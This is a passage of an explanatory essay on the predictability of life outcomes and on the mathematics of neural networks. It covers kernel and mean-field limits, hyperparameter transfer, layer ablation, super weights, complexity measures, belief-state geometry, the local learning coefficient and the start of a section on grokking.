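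Salganik and colleagues scored the 160 valid entries by how much they reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A perfect prediction scores 1 and the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best score for grades was 0.19, so the typical error was only about 10 percent smaller than if the team had predicted the same grade for every child. A simple model did nearly as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

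Although the teams used many different methods, their predictions were also closer to one another than the best of them were to the actual outcomes. This suggests that a better algorithm would not have extracted much more from the same data.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data were missing. They divide prediction error into learning error, which a better algorithm or more training cases could reduce, and irreducible error, which remains because children with identical records have different outcomes. If two children with the same record get grades of 2.0 and 4.0, the best prediction for both is 3.0, which is wrong by a full point for each child.

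One boy, whom they call Charles, got 1.75, but the best algorithm had predicted 3.15. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but in the term being measured he had moved to the basement, where he often played video games. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. The interviewers also found facts that a survey could have recorded but had not. They did not find a small set of extra questions that would have improved the predictions much. The published version, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), concludes that unpredictability should be expected in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

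The interviews make irreducible error plausible but cannot show how large it is. The data contain nearly 13,000 variables, so practically no two children have identical records to compare. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object more generally that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the information someone has measured. Better measurements make some of what looked like chance predictable, and nobody can know in advance how much. Yan and Rahal expect further gains from government records and from sources like the essays children write about themselves.

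A later challenge in the Netherlands, described in *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), paired a survey that asks a small sample about many topics with government registers that follow the whole population. The task was to predict whether residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports that the births remained difficult to predict with both kinds of data. It also uses research on reproductive physiology and unplanned births to simulate how much of the variation is due to chance, which limits the accuracy of any method. Yan and Rahal could still reply that no source was both detailed and large, since the survey sample had only 1,382 people with known outcomes.

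### What separates the successes from the failure

The forces between atoms are the same in every protein, and the physics of air is the same everywhere. The relationship between a child's home life and grades presumably varies between schools and families. But changes in that relationship over time cannot explain the failure of the Fragile Families Challenge, because the families used for training and testing lived through the same years.

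The amount of data differed enormously. AlphaFold learned from the structures of many thousands of proteins, and Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that it was built on decades of experimental work. GenCast had 40 years of global weather data, whereas the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had 2,121 training cases, far fewer than the number of variables. The Dutch registers, which cover an entire country, suggest that a larger sample alone is not enough.

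Missing inputs seem to be the most important difference among the three cases. A protein's sequence can be known exactly, and it largely determines the protein's shape. The state of the atmosphere is known only in part, and the gaps cause larger errors with each day of the forecast. The children's outcomes came six years after the last measurement, so the events in between were not measured. This explanation also fits the differences within each case, such as AlphaFold's lower accuracy on proteins whose shape depends on other chains. However, the three cases differ in many ways at once, so they cannot show how much each condition contributes.

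### Prediction without understanding

David Krakauer (2023), in *Unifying complexity science and machine learning*, sees the two fields as different ways of dealing with systems that short equations don't fit. Machine learning aims at fine-grained prediction by fitting a model with an enormous number of parameters to the details. Complexity science aims at a coarse-grained understanding, so it looks for a few summary variables and the relations between them.

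Krakauer points out that a trained network may be too complicated to write down usefully even though the procedure that produced it is simple. The same holds for natural selection, which can be described in a paragraph but produces both bacteria and mammals. He proposes using large networks as an "algorithmic telescope", an instrument that picks out regularities from which people can build theories. In one of his examples, researchers trained a network on data about dark matter and then searched for short formulas that reproduced what it had learned. The example shows that people can get from prediction to theory this way, but not that they usually will. AlphaFold's accurate predictions came without any short formula for how proteins fold.

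AlphaFold therefore seriously weakens Hayek's claim that prediction needs an explicit theory. Nobody can state a rule for deriving a protein's shape from its sequence and apply it by hand, yet the network precisely predicts the shapes of proteins unlike those it was trained on. Hayek's thought experiment about computers found in nature would now end differently, at least if the finders could collect enough records of what the machines did.

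People did put some theory into these systems. AlphaFold's designers built in the fact that the distances between any three points must form a triangle, along with other geometric and physical constraints. GenCast was trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. So these successes show that prediction doesn't require a complete theory of how the output depends on the input, but not that it requires no theory at all.

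Hayek's argument about missing facts holds up much better. Wherever the relevant facts were unavailable, the learned models gave only probabilities or did little better than an average, and more computing power did not supply the facts. None of the three cases is a market, which poses a difficulty that proteins and the atmosphere don't. Traders who learn of a price forecast can act on it and so change the price.

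## How much of a neural network can be explained by averaging over its weights?

Before training, a network's weights are independent random numbers, so a wide network starts out as a problem of disorganized complexity. The statistical methods used for gases describe such a network almost completely. They also explain part of training, and developers use the results to choose settings for large models. But averages over the weights don't explain what a network learns from structured data, and some parts of a trained network matter far too much to average over.

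### The untrained network

The simplest example is a network with one layer of n units and a single number as its output:

f(x) = (1/√n) · [v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x) + … + vₙφ(wₙ·x)]

Here x is the input, wᵢ·x is unit i's weighted sum, φ is a fixed function such as ReLU, and vᵢ is the weight on the unit's output. Suppose every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

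For a given input, the n terms in the brackets are independent random numbers. Their mean is zero, because each vᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive, and they all have the same variance, s. The variances of independent terms add, so the sum has variance n·s. Dividing the sum by √n divides its variance by n, so f(x) has variance s at any width. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of f(x) approaches a bell curve, or Gaussian, as n grows. If φ is ReLU and the input has length 1, s is 1/2, so the output has a standard deviation of about 0.71.

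The outputs for two different inputs are correlated because they come from the same weights. Their covariance is the average of φ(w·x)·φ(w·x′) over all possible w. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, it is 1/(2π), or about 0.16. Mathematicians call this kind of function of two inputs a kernel. In the infinite-width limit, where every layer has infinitely many units, the kernel completely determines how the outputs of untrained networks are distributed. The same holds for networks with many layers, whose kernel can be calculated one layer at a time.

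### Small changes that add up

Gradient descent makes the weights depend on one another, because it adjusts them all to reduce the same error. But in a very wide network with the 1/√n scaling, each weight barely moves during training, so averaging over the weights can still work.

Suppose the network has 10,000 units, the input has length 1 and the output is too low by 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, and each effect contains the factor 1/√n, which is 1/100. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 1, vᵢ changes by φ(wᵢ·x)/100. This change is usually less than 0.01, while the weights themselves have a typical size of 1.

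Each of these changes adds φ(wᵢ·x)²/10,000 to the output. None of the additions is negative, so they don't cancel as the random initial terms did, and together they raise the output by about 0.5. The changes in the wᵢ raise it by another 0.5. In total the output rises by 1, which removes the whole error, although hardly any weight moves by more than 0.03.

The step also changes the output for every other input x′. The size of that change is the error times the step size times

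K(x, x′) = the average over units of φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·x′) + vᵢ²φ′(wᵢ·x)φ′(wᵢ·x′)(x·x′),

where φ′ is the slope of φ. In the example, K is 1 when x′ equals x and about 0.16 when they are at right angles, so correcting the output for x raises the output for a perpendicular input by about 0.16.

This K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* for networks of any depth. They proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the choice of φ and the spread of the initial weights. They also proved that in this limit the kernel stays the same throughout training.

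With a fixed kernel and a squared loss, training becomes a linear problem with an exact solution. The error splits into components, and each shrinks exponentially at its own rate. For example, after 5 units of time, a component with rate 1 falls to less than 1 percent of its starting size, while a component with rate 0.01 is still at 95 percent. Jacot and colleagues suggest this is a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow components, which may be mostly noise.

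*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide ReLU network, once fully trained, makes the same predictions as kernel regression. Kernel regression is an older statistical method that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples, as measured by the kernel. Someone who knows the training data can therefore compute such a network's predictions without knowing any of its weights, so in the limit of infinite width, averaging over the weights precisely predicts every output.

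Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behavior "lazy training" and showed that it comes from the scale of the model's output rather than from width. Multiplying the output by a large number α makes almost any model lazy, provided its output starts at zero. Changing the weights by an amount of order 1/α is then enough to fit the data, so the model behaves as if it were linear in its weights. For networks with one hidden layer of n units and a factor a in front of the sum, they bound a measure of the departure from lazy behavior by roughly 1/√n + 1/(n·a). Both terms vanish as n grows if a is 1/√n, but the second term stays at 1 if a is 1/n.

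### Scalings in which the features change

With 1/n scaling, the output is an average over units instead of a sum divided by √n. The output starts close to zero because positive and negative terms cancel, so the weights have to move a long way to produce anything useful. For this to happen, the learning rate (the size of the training steps) must grow in proportion to n. Each weight then moves by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, and the units end up responding to different properties of the input than they did at the start.

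Averaging still works here, though the population of units being averaged is changing. One unit affects another only through the network's total error, and each of the n units contributes about 1/n of that error. Mathematicians can therefore write an equation for the probability distribution of the units' weights instead of following each unit. This is called a mean-field theory, after theories in physics in which each particle responds only to the average influence of all the others.

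Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, show the difference with an experiment adapted from Chizat's. They trained a "student" network of 200 units to imitate a "teacher" network of three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell, but the student's weights hardly moved, so nobody could have found the teacher's directions by looking at the weights.

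For deeper networks, Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified a large family of scalings. In each one, powers of the width n determine the multiplier on every layer's weights, the spread of their initial values and the learning rate. Setting aside scalings in which the numbers blow up or the output never changes, they proved that there are two kinds of infinite-width limit. Either training follows a fixed kernel, or the features in the last hidden layer change by an amount that doesn't vanish with width. No scaling in the family does both. (The proof assumes that φ is one of two smooth functions and that the number of training steps doesn't grow with the width.)

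The kernel limit leaves out feature learning, a serious defect in a model of real networks. Developers usually pretrain a network on a large body of data and then adapt it to other tasks, which helps because the features it has learned are useful for those tasks too. Under the kernel scaling, training changes the activations of a network n units wide by only about 1/√n, or 1 percent when n is 10,000. In the limit it doesn't change them at all, so a new output layer trained on top of them does no better than it would on random features.

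Yang and Hu's alternative is the maximal-update scaling, which lets every layer's weights change as much as possible without the network's values growing without bound. They computed its infinite-width limit for Word2Vec, an early method that represents words as lists of numbers. With this scaling, the names of American cities and states separated into two groups, while under the kernel scaling their arrangement was essentially random. The infinitely wide network also solved word analogies better than finite networks, which approached its performance as they got wider.

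Feature learning is therefore compatible with disorganized complexity in at least one sense. Yang and Hu's method works because, at every point in training, the activations in a very wide layer behave roughly like independent draws from a single distribution, which changes as the network trains.

### What developers get from the averages

The most useful result is a way to choose training settings, or hyperparameters, for models too expensive to train more than once. The most important of these is the learning rate. Training takes too long if the rate is too low, and the loss may never settle if it is too high. Yang and Hu found that, under the usual scaling, the highest workable learning rate falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the network's width. Increasing the width from 128 to 8,192 would therefore lower that rate by a factor of 64, and a developer who reused the small model's rate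 could ruin the large model's training.

Under the maximal-update scaling, the best learning rate hardly depends on width. Simon and colleagues reproduce a test on transformers, the type of network used for most language models, in which the best rate dropped steadily as width increased under the usual scaling but stayed nearly constant under the new one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), a sequel to Yang and Hu's paper, used this to choose a large model's settings by tuning a small one. It tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for a model with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as training the large model, and the large model did better than the published results for the version of GPT-3 of that size.

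This is good evidence that averages capture something real about large networks, since a theory of infinitely wide networks predicted a quantity that developers can measure in finite ones. But the explanation is incomplete. Simon and colleagues note that the theory describes a limit, while its practical value depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as the width grows. Later work suggests that a few summary statistics of the network stop changing early and largely determine those settings.

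Another regularity concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. If the loss were a simple bowl with curvature c, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η would multiply the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. When c is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In real networks trained on all their data at once, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays there. With a learning rate of 0.02, for example, it should level off near 100. Mathematicians can explain fairly well why the sharpness stops at that value, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

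A rougher statistical argument helps explain why training succeeds. Gradient descent could get stuck at a point where every direction leads uphill. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, argues that with a billion weights such a point is extremely unlikely, unless the loss is already close to its minimum. The directions are not independent, so the implied probability can't be taken literally, but the argument shows why intuitions from hills and valleys in three dimensions are a poor guide.

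### The cost of leaving features out

Chizat and colleagues tested lazy training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained widened versions of two well-known image networks, once normally and once with the output multiplied by ten million to make them lazy. The normally trained networks classified 89.7 and 91.0 percent of the test images correctly. The lazy networks got 61.7 and 56.7 percent right, worse than older methods that don't learn features, the best of which reached 84.2 percent.

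These numbers probably overstate the weakness of kernels. The lazy networks got only 55 to 61 percent of their own training images right, because their linear problem was very slow to solve numerically. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* used a design that avoids this difficulty, and its kernel reached 77.4 percent, which narrows the gap from about 30 points to about 12 to 14. The gap is still large, and Chizat and colleagues reasonably conclude that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of networks on hard tasks. Simon and colleagues report that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, is sometimes close to linear in the weights, so kernels may be more useful there.

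Mean-field theories don't have this defect, but they have more trouble with structured data. An ordinary gas at rest is easy to describe because its molecules' velocities follow a curve of known shape with one adjustable number, the temperature. A unit that takes a whole CIFAR-10 photograph as input has 3,072 incoming weights, and the distribution of units in a trained network can have any shape in a space with that many dimensions, so a few numbers may not be enough to summarize it.

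For example, the student network's two hundred units in the earlier experiment gathered around three directions, so describing the population takes much less space than listing all the weights. But those directions came from the teacher, and no theory of averages could have supplied them. When a network is trained on photographs or text, that data takes the teacher's place. Averaging over the units removes the repetition among them and leaves the organization that the network learned from the data.

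Theorists have mostly avoided the problem by assuming simple data, such as inputs drawn from a bell curve and a correct answer that depends on only a few directions in the input. For such data, they can prove that networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernels. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the field's open problems, and remark that people invented deep learning partly because nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats.

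### Learning mechanics and renormalization

In the same paper, Simon and colleagues argue that these results are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They think it is nearly hopeless to follow individual weights in a large system, and they want a theory that makes exact, testable predictions about coarse statistics of training, the features and the finished network. They compare their program to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They concede that their theory by itself will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, such as what a feature represents.

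Simon and colleagues say that the theory should not aim to describe everything. Like Hayek's pattern predictions, it is meant to cover regularities and leave out particulars. They name complexity as the obstacle. Data are not missing here, since every weight, activation and training example is available.

The program rests on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Making the network bigger would then reduce the error of the approximation. Nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it, but Simon and colleagues say that a benefit a network could get only by being finite would count against it.

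Theorists also haven't settled which infinite network is the right one. In a network with very many layers, for example, they can scale each layer's contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth, and the two choices lead to qualitatively different solutions. If they let only the width grow and keep the amount of data fixed, the network can fit all its training examples perfectly, which hides how model size affects performance. To study that effect, they need to let the network and the data grow together.

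Some AI safety researchers propose borrowing a different tool from physics called renormalization, which finds out which details of a system still matter at a larger scale. For example, neighbors in a row of magnets that each point up or down might have a correlation of 0.9. If a physicist averages over every second magnet, the remaining ones form a new row in which neighbors have a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81. After five rounds the correlation is about 0.03, and the remaining magnets can be treated as practically independent. A system can therefore be organized at a small scale without being organized at a larger one.

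*Opportunity Space* (Greenspan, 2025), a research proposal developed with Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira, suggests treating both a network's activations and the process that generates its data as statistical systems of this kind. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a program for deciding when fine-grained fluctuations in a network can safely be ignored.

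The proposal addresses the right question, because a summary of a network is useful only if what it leaves out doesn't matter. It is harder to carry out for a network than for a row of magnets, where it is obvious that neighbors should be grouped together, because the units in a layer have no natural order. The proposal also aims for worst-case guarantees, which averages don't usually provide, since a detail that makes no difference on almost every input could still determine what the model does on a dangerous one.

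### Does the position of a part matter?

Averaging is justified when no single part has much influence and parts can replace one another. Researchers can test this in trained networks by damaging them. Relabeling the units of a layer does not test this, because a unit that keeps all its incoming and outgoing weights does the same thing under any label.

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer took trained image networks and reset one layer at a time, either to its values from before training or to new random values. Resetting some layers to their initial values caused almost no loss of accuracy, while resetting others lowered accuracy to chance. The layers that could be reset fit with lazy training, in which weights hardly need to move. But the large difference between layers counts against any theory that treats all of a network's weights as statistically alike,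 like the molecules of a uniform gas.

Damage from *new* random values is weaker evidence against explaining a network by averages than it seems. Suppose someone redraws all the wᵢ in the 10,000-unit example after training. The changes in the vᵢ added up because each one matched the response of its own unit. The new wᵢ destroy that match, so the network loses most of what it learned. This happens even in the infinite-width limit, where the theory of averages is exactly right, because each weight in a lazy network depends on the others it was trained with, even though the weights are statistically simple.

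Deleting whole layers gives results more favorable to averaging. Veit, Wilber and Belongie, in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), found that removing almost any single layer from a 110-layer residual network hardly affected its accuracy. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it. In an older design without the running total, removing any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

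Language models are residual networks too. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers or swapped neighboring ones. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their accuracy at predicting text. They were most sensitive to changes in the first and last layers. Gromov and colleagues reported in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) that some models could lose up to about half their layers, with a little retraining afterward, before their scores on question-answering tests collapsed.

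A theory of very deep networks predicts some of this tolerance. Suppose that each of 100 layers adds about 1 percent of the final result. Deleting one layer then changes the result by about 1 percent. Swapping two neighboring layers changes it by only about 0.01 percent, because the order affects only how one layer's small addition alters the other's. Reversing all 100 layers, however, changes the order of 4,950 pairs, and these small effects could add up to about half of the result. So the tolerance of small changes supports averaging over nearby layers, but it doesn't show that a layer's position is irrelevant.

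*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), by Sun and colleagues, found that running the middle layers of language models in random or reversed order made performance worse but did not make it collapse. Mathematics and reasoning suffered more than tasks that depend mainly on the meaning of words. Replacing the middle layers with copies of a single one did the most damage, more than skipping them. The middle layers apparently use a common format for their inputs and outputs, which is why each can work in another's place, but they do different jobs.

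The strongest evidence against averaging is that a language model can depend on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues set one of a model's roughly seven billion weights to zero. The model could no longer write sensible text, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to the level of guessing. When they kept that weight and removed 7,000 other unusually large ones, the model did only slightly worse than the intact model. They found such "super weights" in several language models, with at most a handful in each.

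In the infinite-width theories, any single weight has a vanishing influence, which these results contradict for at least a few weights in real models. The derivation at the start of this section also depended on that condition, because a sum of many random terms approaches a bell curve only if no single term supplies a large part of its variance. The 7,000 weights that hardly mattered suggest that the condition holds for most of the others. Super weights are also easy to find, because each produces an extreme activation that Yu and colleagues can detect by running the model once.

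A network's tolerance of damage is hard to interpret because nearly all these experiments measure average performance on standard tests. If removing a layer lowers accuracy by 1 percent, the layer may contribute a little to every answer, or it may be essential for one question in a hundred. The overall score is the same in both cases, but averaging is a good approximation only in the first.

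## Can organized complexity be measured, and what do the measures show in trained networks?

Mathematicians have proposed several measures of organized complexity, but these can give conflicting results for the same object, and no program can compute the most general ones. Researchers have adapted some of the measures to neural networks. In small experiments, one of these separates networks that have learned a general rule from networks that have only memorized their examples. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of the measures predicts how hard a network is to explain.

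### What a measure should do

Cream poured gently onto coffee forms a layer, which takes only a few words to describe. As the two liquids mix, the cream forms swirls that take many more. Once they have mixed completely, a few words are enough again. Entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, rises the whole time, but organized complexity rises and then falls. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) found this pattern in a simulation of two mixing liquids. A measure of organized complexity should therefore be low for both constant and random strings of symbols, and high for some strings in between.

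Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure of how much information a single string contains, fails this test. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer. Choosing a different computer changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. A string of a million ones has a very low K, because a program can print "1" a million times and needs only about 20 bits to store the count. A random string of a million bits has no pattern, so its shortest program practically has to contain the whole string. Fewer than one in a million strings have a program that is 20 or more bits shorter than the string. K is therefore highest for random strings.

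*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of animal photographs with their pixels shuffled. Shuffling raises the pictures' Kolmogorov complexity but leaves practically nothing to learn from them.

### Separating the pattern from the noise

One remedy is to describe a string in two steps and count only the first. The first step names a set S that contains the string, and the second says which member of the set it is. Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, is the length of the shortest adequate first step:

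soph(x) = min { K(S) : x is in S and K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c }

K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S, |S| is the number of strings in S, and c is a small allowance. The condition means x must be a typical member of S, with no further pattern that would make it easier to pick out. For a constant string, S can contain just that string. For a random string, S can be the set of all strings of the same length. Both sets have short descriptions, so both strings have low sophistication, as required.

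Strings with high sophistication are surprisingly hard to find. A string made by repeating 1,000 random bits a thousand times has both randomness and order, but its sophistication is low because it is a typical member of the set of all strings made by repeating a 1,000-bit block, and that set takes one line to describe. Finzi and colleagues explain that the difficulty is general. Mathematicians know that very sophisticated strings exist, but they cannot identify one. By a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, any given system of axioms cannot prove that a particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above some limit, often no more than a few thousand bits. It can't prove sophistication above that limit either.

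Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's effective complexity replaces the set with a probability distribution E:

EC(x) = min { K(E) : K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ }

Again x must be typical of E. H(E) is the entropy of the distribution, the average number of bits needed to say which outcome occurred, and Δ is a small allowance. So describing x by means of E must take at most slightly more bits than the shortest program for x, and the effective complexity counts only the part of that description that covers regularities. Gell-Mann and Lloyd accepted that someone has to decide which regularities matter. In an old recording of a song, for example, the crackle is noise to a musician but a regularity to an engineer who studies worn records.

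Charles Bennett's logical depth measures time instead of length:

depth(x) = min { running time of p : U(p) = x and length of p ≤ K(x) + s }

The logical depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one. Constant and random strings are both shallow, since a computer can print them directly. A deep string is one that a short program produces only after a long computation.

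Depth and sophistication can disagree. If a ten-line program needs a year to print its result, and no program of about the same length is faster, the result is deep but not sophisticated, since ten lines describe it. Finzi and colleagues note that later work proved the two measures equivalent, but the equivalence relies on the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A year is negligible on that scale, so the two measures can still disagree about ordinary objects.

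### A measure that can be computed by hand

James Crutchfield and Karl Young's statistical complexity applies to a process that produces symbols, not to a single string. It groups together all the pasts that lead to the same probabilities for every possible future. Each group is called a causal state. If the process is in state s a fraction pₛ of the time, its statistical complexity is

C = −Σ pₛ log₂ pₛ

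Statistical complexity is the average number of bits about the past that an ideal predictor has to store. The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains even with that information.

Past tosses of a fair coin don't affect future ones, so there is only one causal state. C is 0, and the entropy rate is 1 bit per toss. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has two causal states, one after each symbol, and the process spends half its time in each. C is therefore 1 bit, the information needed to record which symbol came last. That symbol determines the next one, so the entropy rate is 0.

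The golden-mean process is a random sequence in which two zeros never occur in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0 it is always 1. The process again has two causal states, one after a 1 and one after a 0. Since half of all ones are followed by a zero, it spends 2/3 of its time in the first state and 1/3 in the second. The uncertainty about the next symbol is 1 bit in the first state and 0 in the second, so the entropy rate is 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 0, or about 0.67 bits. The statistical complexity is −(2/3)·log₂(2/3) − (1/3)·log₂(1/3), or about 0.92 bits.

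Statistical complexity is zero for both constant and random sequences, as a measure of organized complexity should be. But it is higher for an alternating sequence, which is perfectly regular, than for the golden-mean process. A process that endlessly repeats one block of 1,024 symbols has a statistical complexity of 10 bits, provided the block isn't itself a shorter block repeated. Statistical complexity measures the memory that prediction requires, which isn't always what people mean by organization.

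Computing the measure for a real source also requires knowing or estimating its causal states. The problem is more basic for Kolmogorov complexity, sophistication, effective complexity and logical depth, because no program can calculate them for every string. A file compressor gives an upper bound on K, but its failure to find a pattern doesn't prove that there is none.

### Belief states inside a transformer

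Crutchfield's approach, known as computational mechanics, predicts what should be inside a network that predicts well. Suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, R forever, where R is a random bit. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the pattern. An observer who doesn't know the position starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. These probabilities are called a belief state, and they change with each symbol the observer sees. If the first symbol is a 1, it came from the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and from the random bit with probability 1/3. If the second symbol is also a 1, it must be the random bit, so the next symbol will be 0.

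In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether trained transformers contain such belief states. They trained a transformer on Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For Mess3, these points form a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale.

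Shai and colleagues then recorded the 64 activations in the last layer's running total, or residual stream, for every possible input. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of activations that came closest to the correct belief states. Plotting these sums reproduced the fractal. It formed gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the other 80 percent. The fractal was not an artifact of the method, because when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the middle of the triangle.

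Mess3 is a fairly weak test, though, because the belief state is closely tied to the probabilities of the next symbol, which the network has to compute anyway. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The network still represented these states differently, but only in the activations of all its layers combined. When the researchers compared distances between the network's representations with distances between the true belief states, R² was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For distances between next-symbol predictions, R² was only 0.31.

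This is good evidence that a small network can learn more of a source's structure than it needs for its next prediction, but it doesn't measure the network's complexity. The researchers knew the hidden states because they had built the sources, whereas nobody has a complete list of the hidden states behind ordinary text. Fractals like that of Mess3 are also a problem for statistical complexity itself. It can be infinite for a source with only a few hidden states, because a perfect predictor may need infinitely many causal states.

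### The local learning coefficient

Another approach measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of structural information matters because two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently. They may then behave differently on new inputs, which can't be seen from the training loss.

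The local learning coefficient, λ, comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose weights are partly redundant. Consider all the weight settings near a trained network whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor. Suppose a network has two weights and the extra loss is w₁² + w₂². The region is then a disk with area π·ε, so λ is 1. If the extra loss is just w₁², the second weight makes no difference, the region is a strip, and λ is 1/2. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 then shrinks the disk's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. When all d weights matter independently, λ is d/2, and redundancy makes it smaller.

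The coefficient can also be understood as a description length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove that describing a setting of the model and then using it to encode n independent examples can take about λ·log n more bits than encoding them with the true distribution already known. For a million examples, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits.

Bayesian learning, which updates the probability of each weight setting as data arrive, therefore trades accuracy against simplicity. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the approximate penalty for a region of weights, for n examples, as n·L + λ·ln n, where L is the region's loss. The region with the lower penalty is more probable. If a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 100, their penalties with 10,000 examples are about 5,092 and 5,821, so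 the simple solution is more probable. With a million, the penalties are about 500,138 and 491,382, so the complex solution is more probable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution could be one the developers didn't intend. The result is about Bayesian learning, and it is still unclear how closely gradient descent follows it.

Nobody can calculate λ directly for a large network. The usual estimator is

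λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of nearby weights − loss of the trained weights)

To make the estimate, a program changes the weights at random while pulling them back toward the trained network and toward low loss. The setting nβ controls the strength of the pull toward low loss. Without the pull toward the trained network, a weight whose loss curve is a simple bowl adds 1/2 to the estimate, however steep the bowl, and a weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing.

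Urdshals and colleagues compared this estimate with compressibility in Pythia language models of 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using copies that the developers had saved throughout training. They compressed each copy by rounding its weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values, and looked for the fewest values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. Copies with a larger λ̂ needed more values. Over a large part of training, a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98.

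The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers left some copies out of the fits and because both quantities rise during training, so they would be correlated even if each only tracked training time. The results also varied with the method of compression. When the researchers split weight matrices into smaller factors instead of rounding, the relationship largely held but flattened late in the training of the largest model. When they removed attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, the curves were too irregular to compare with λ̂.

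Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are unrealistic. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, and they change with nβ, although in theory they should not. With nβ set to 30, as in their work, an estimate of 100 means that the average loss rose by more than 3 as the weights moved away from their trained values. That is a large increase for a quantity meant to describe the immediate surroundings of the trained network. The estimates may still rank copies of one model correctly, which is how the researchers use them.

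### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begins to answer new examples correctly. Researchers call this grokking. It is a useful test for a complexity measure because the network's accuracy on the training examples is almost perfect both when it memorizes and when it later generalizes.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, where only the remainder after division by 113 counts, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The networks trained on 20 or 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, depending on the operation.

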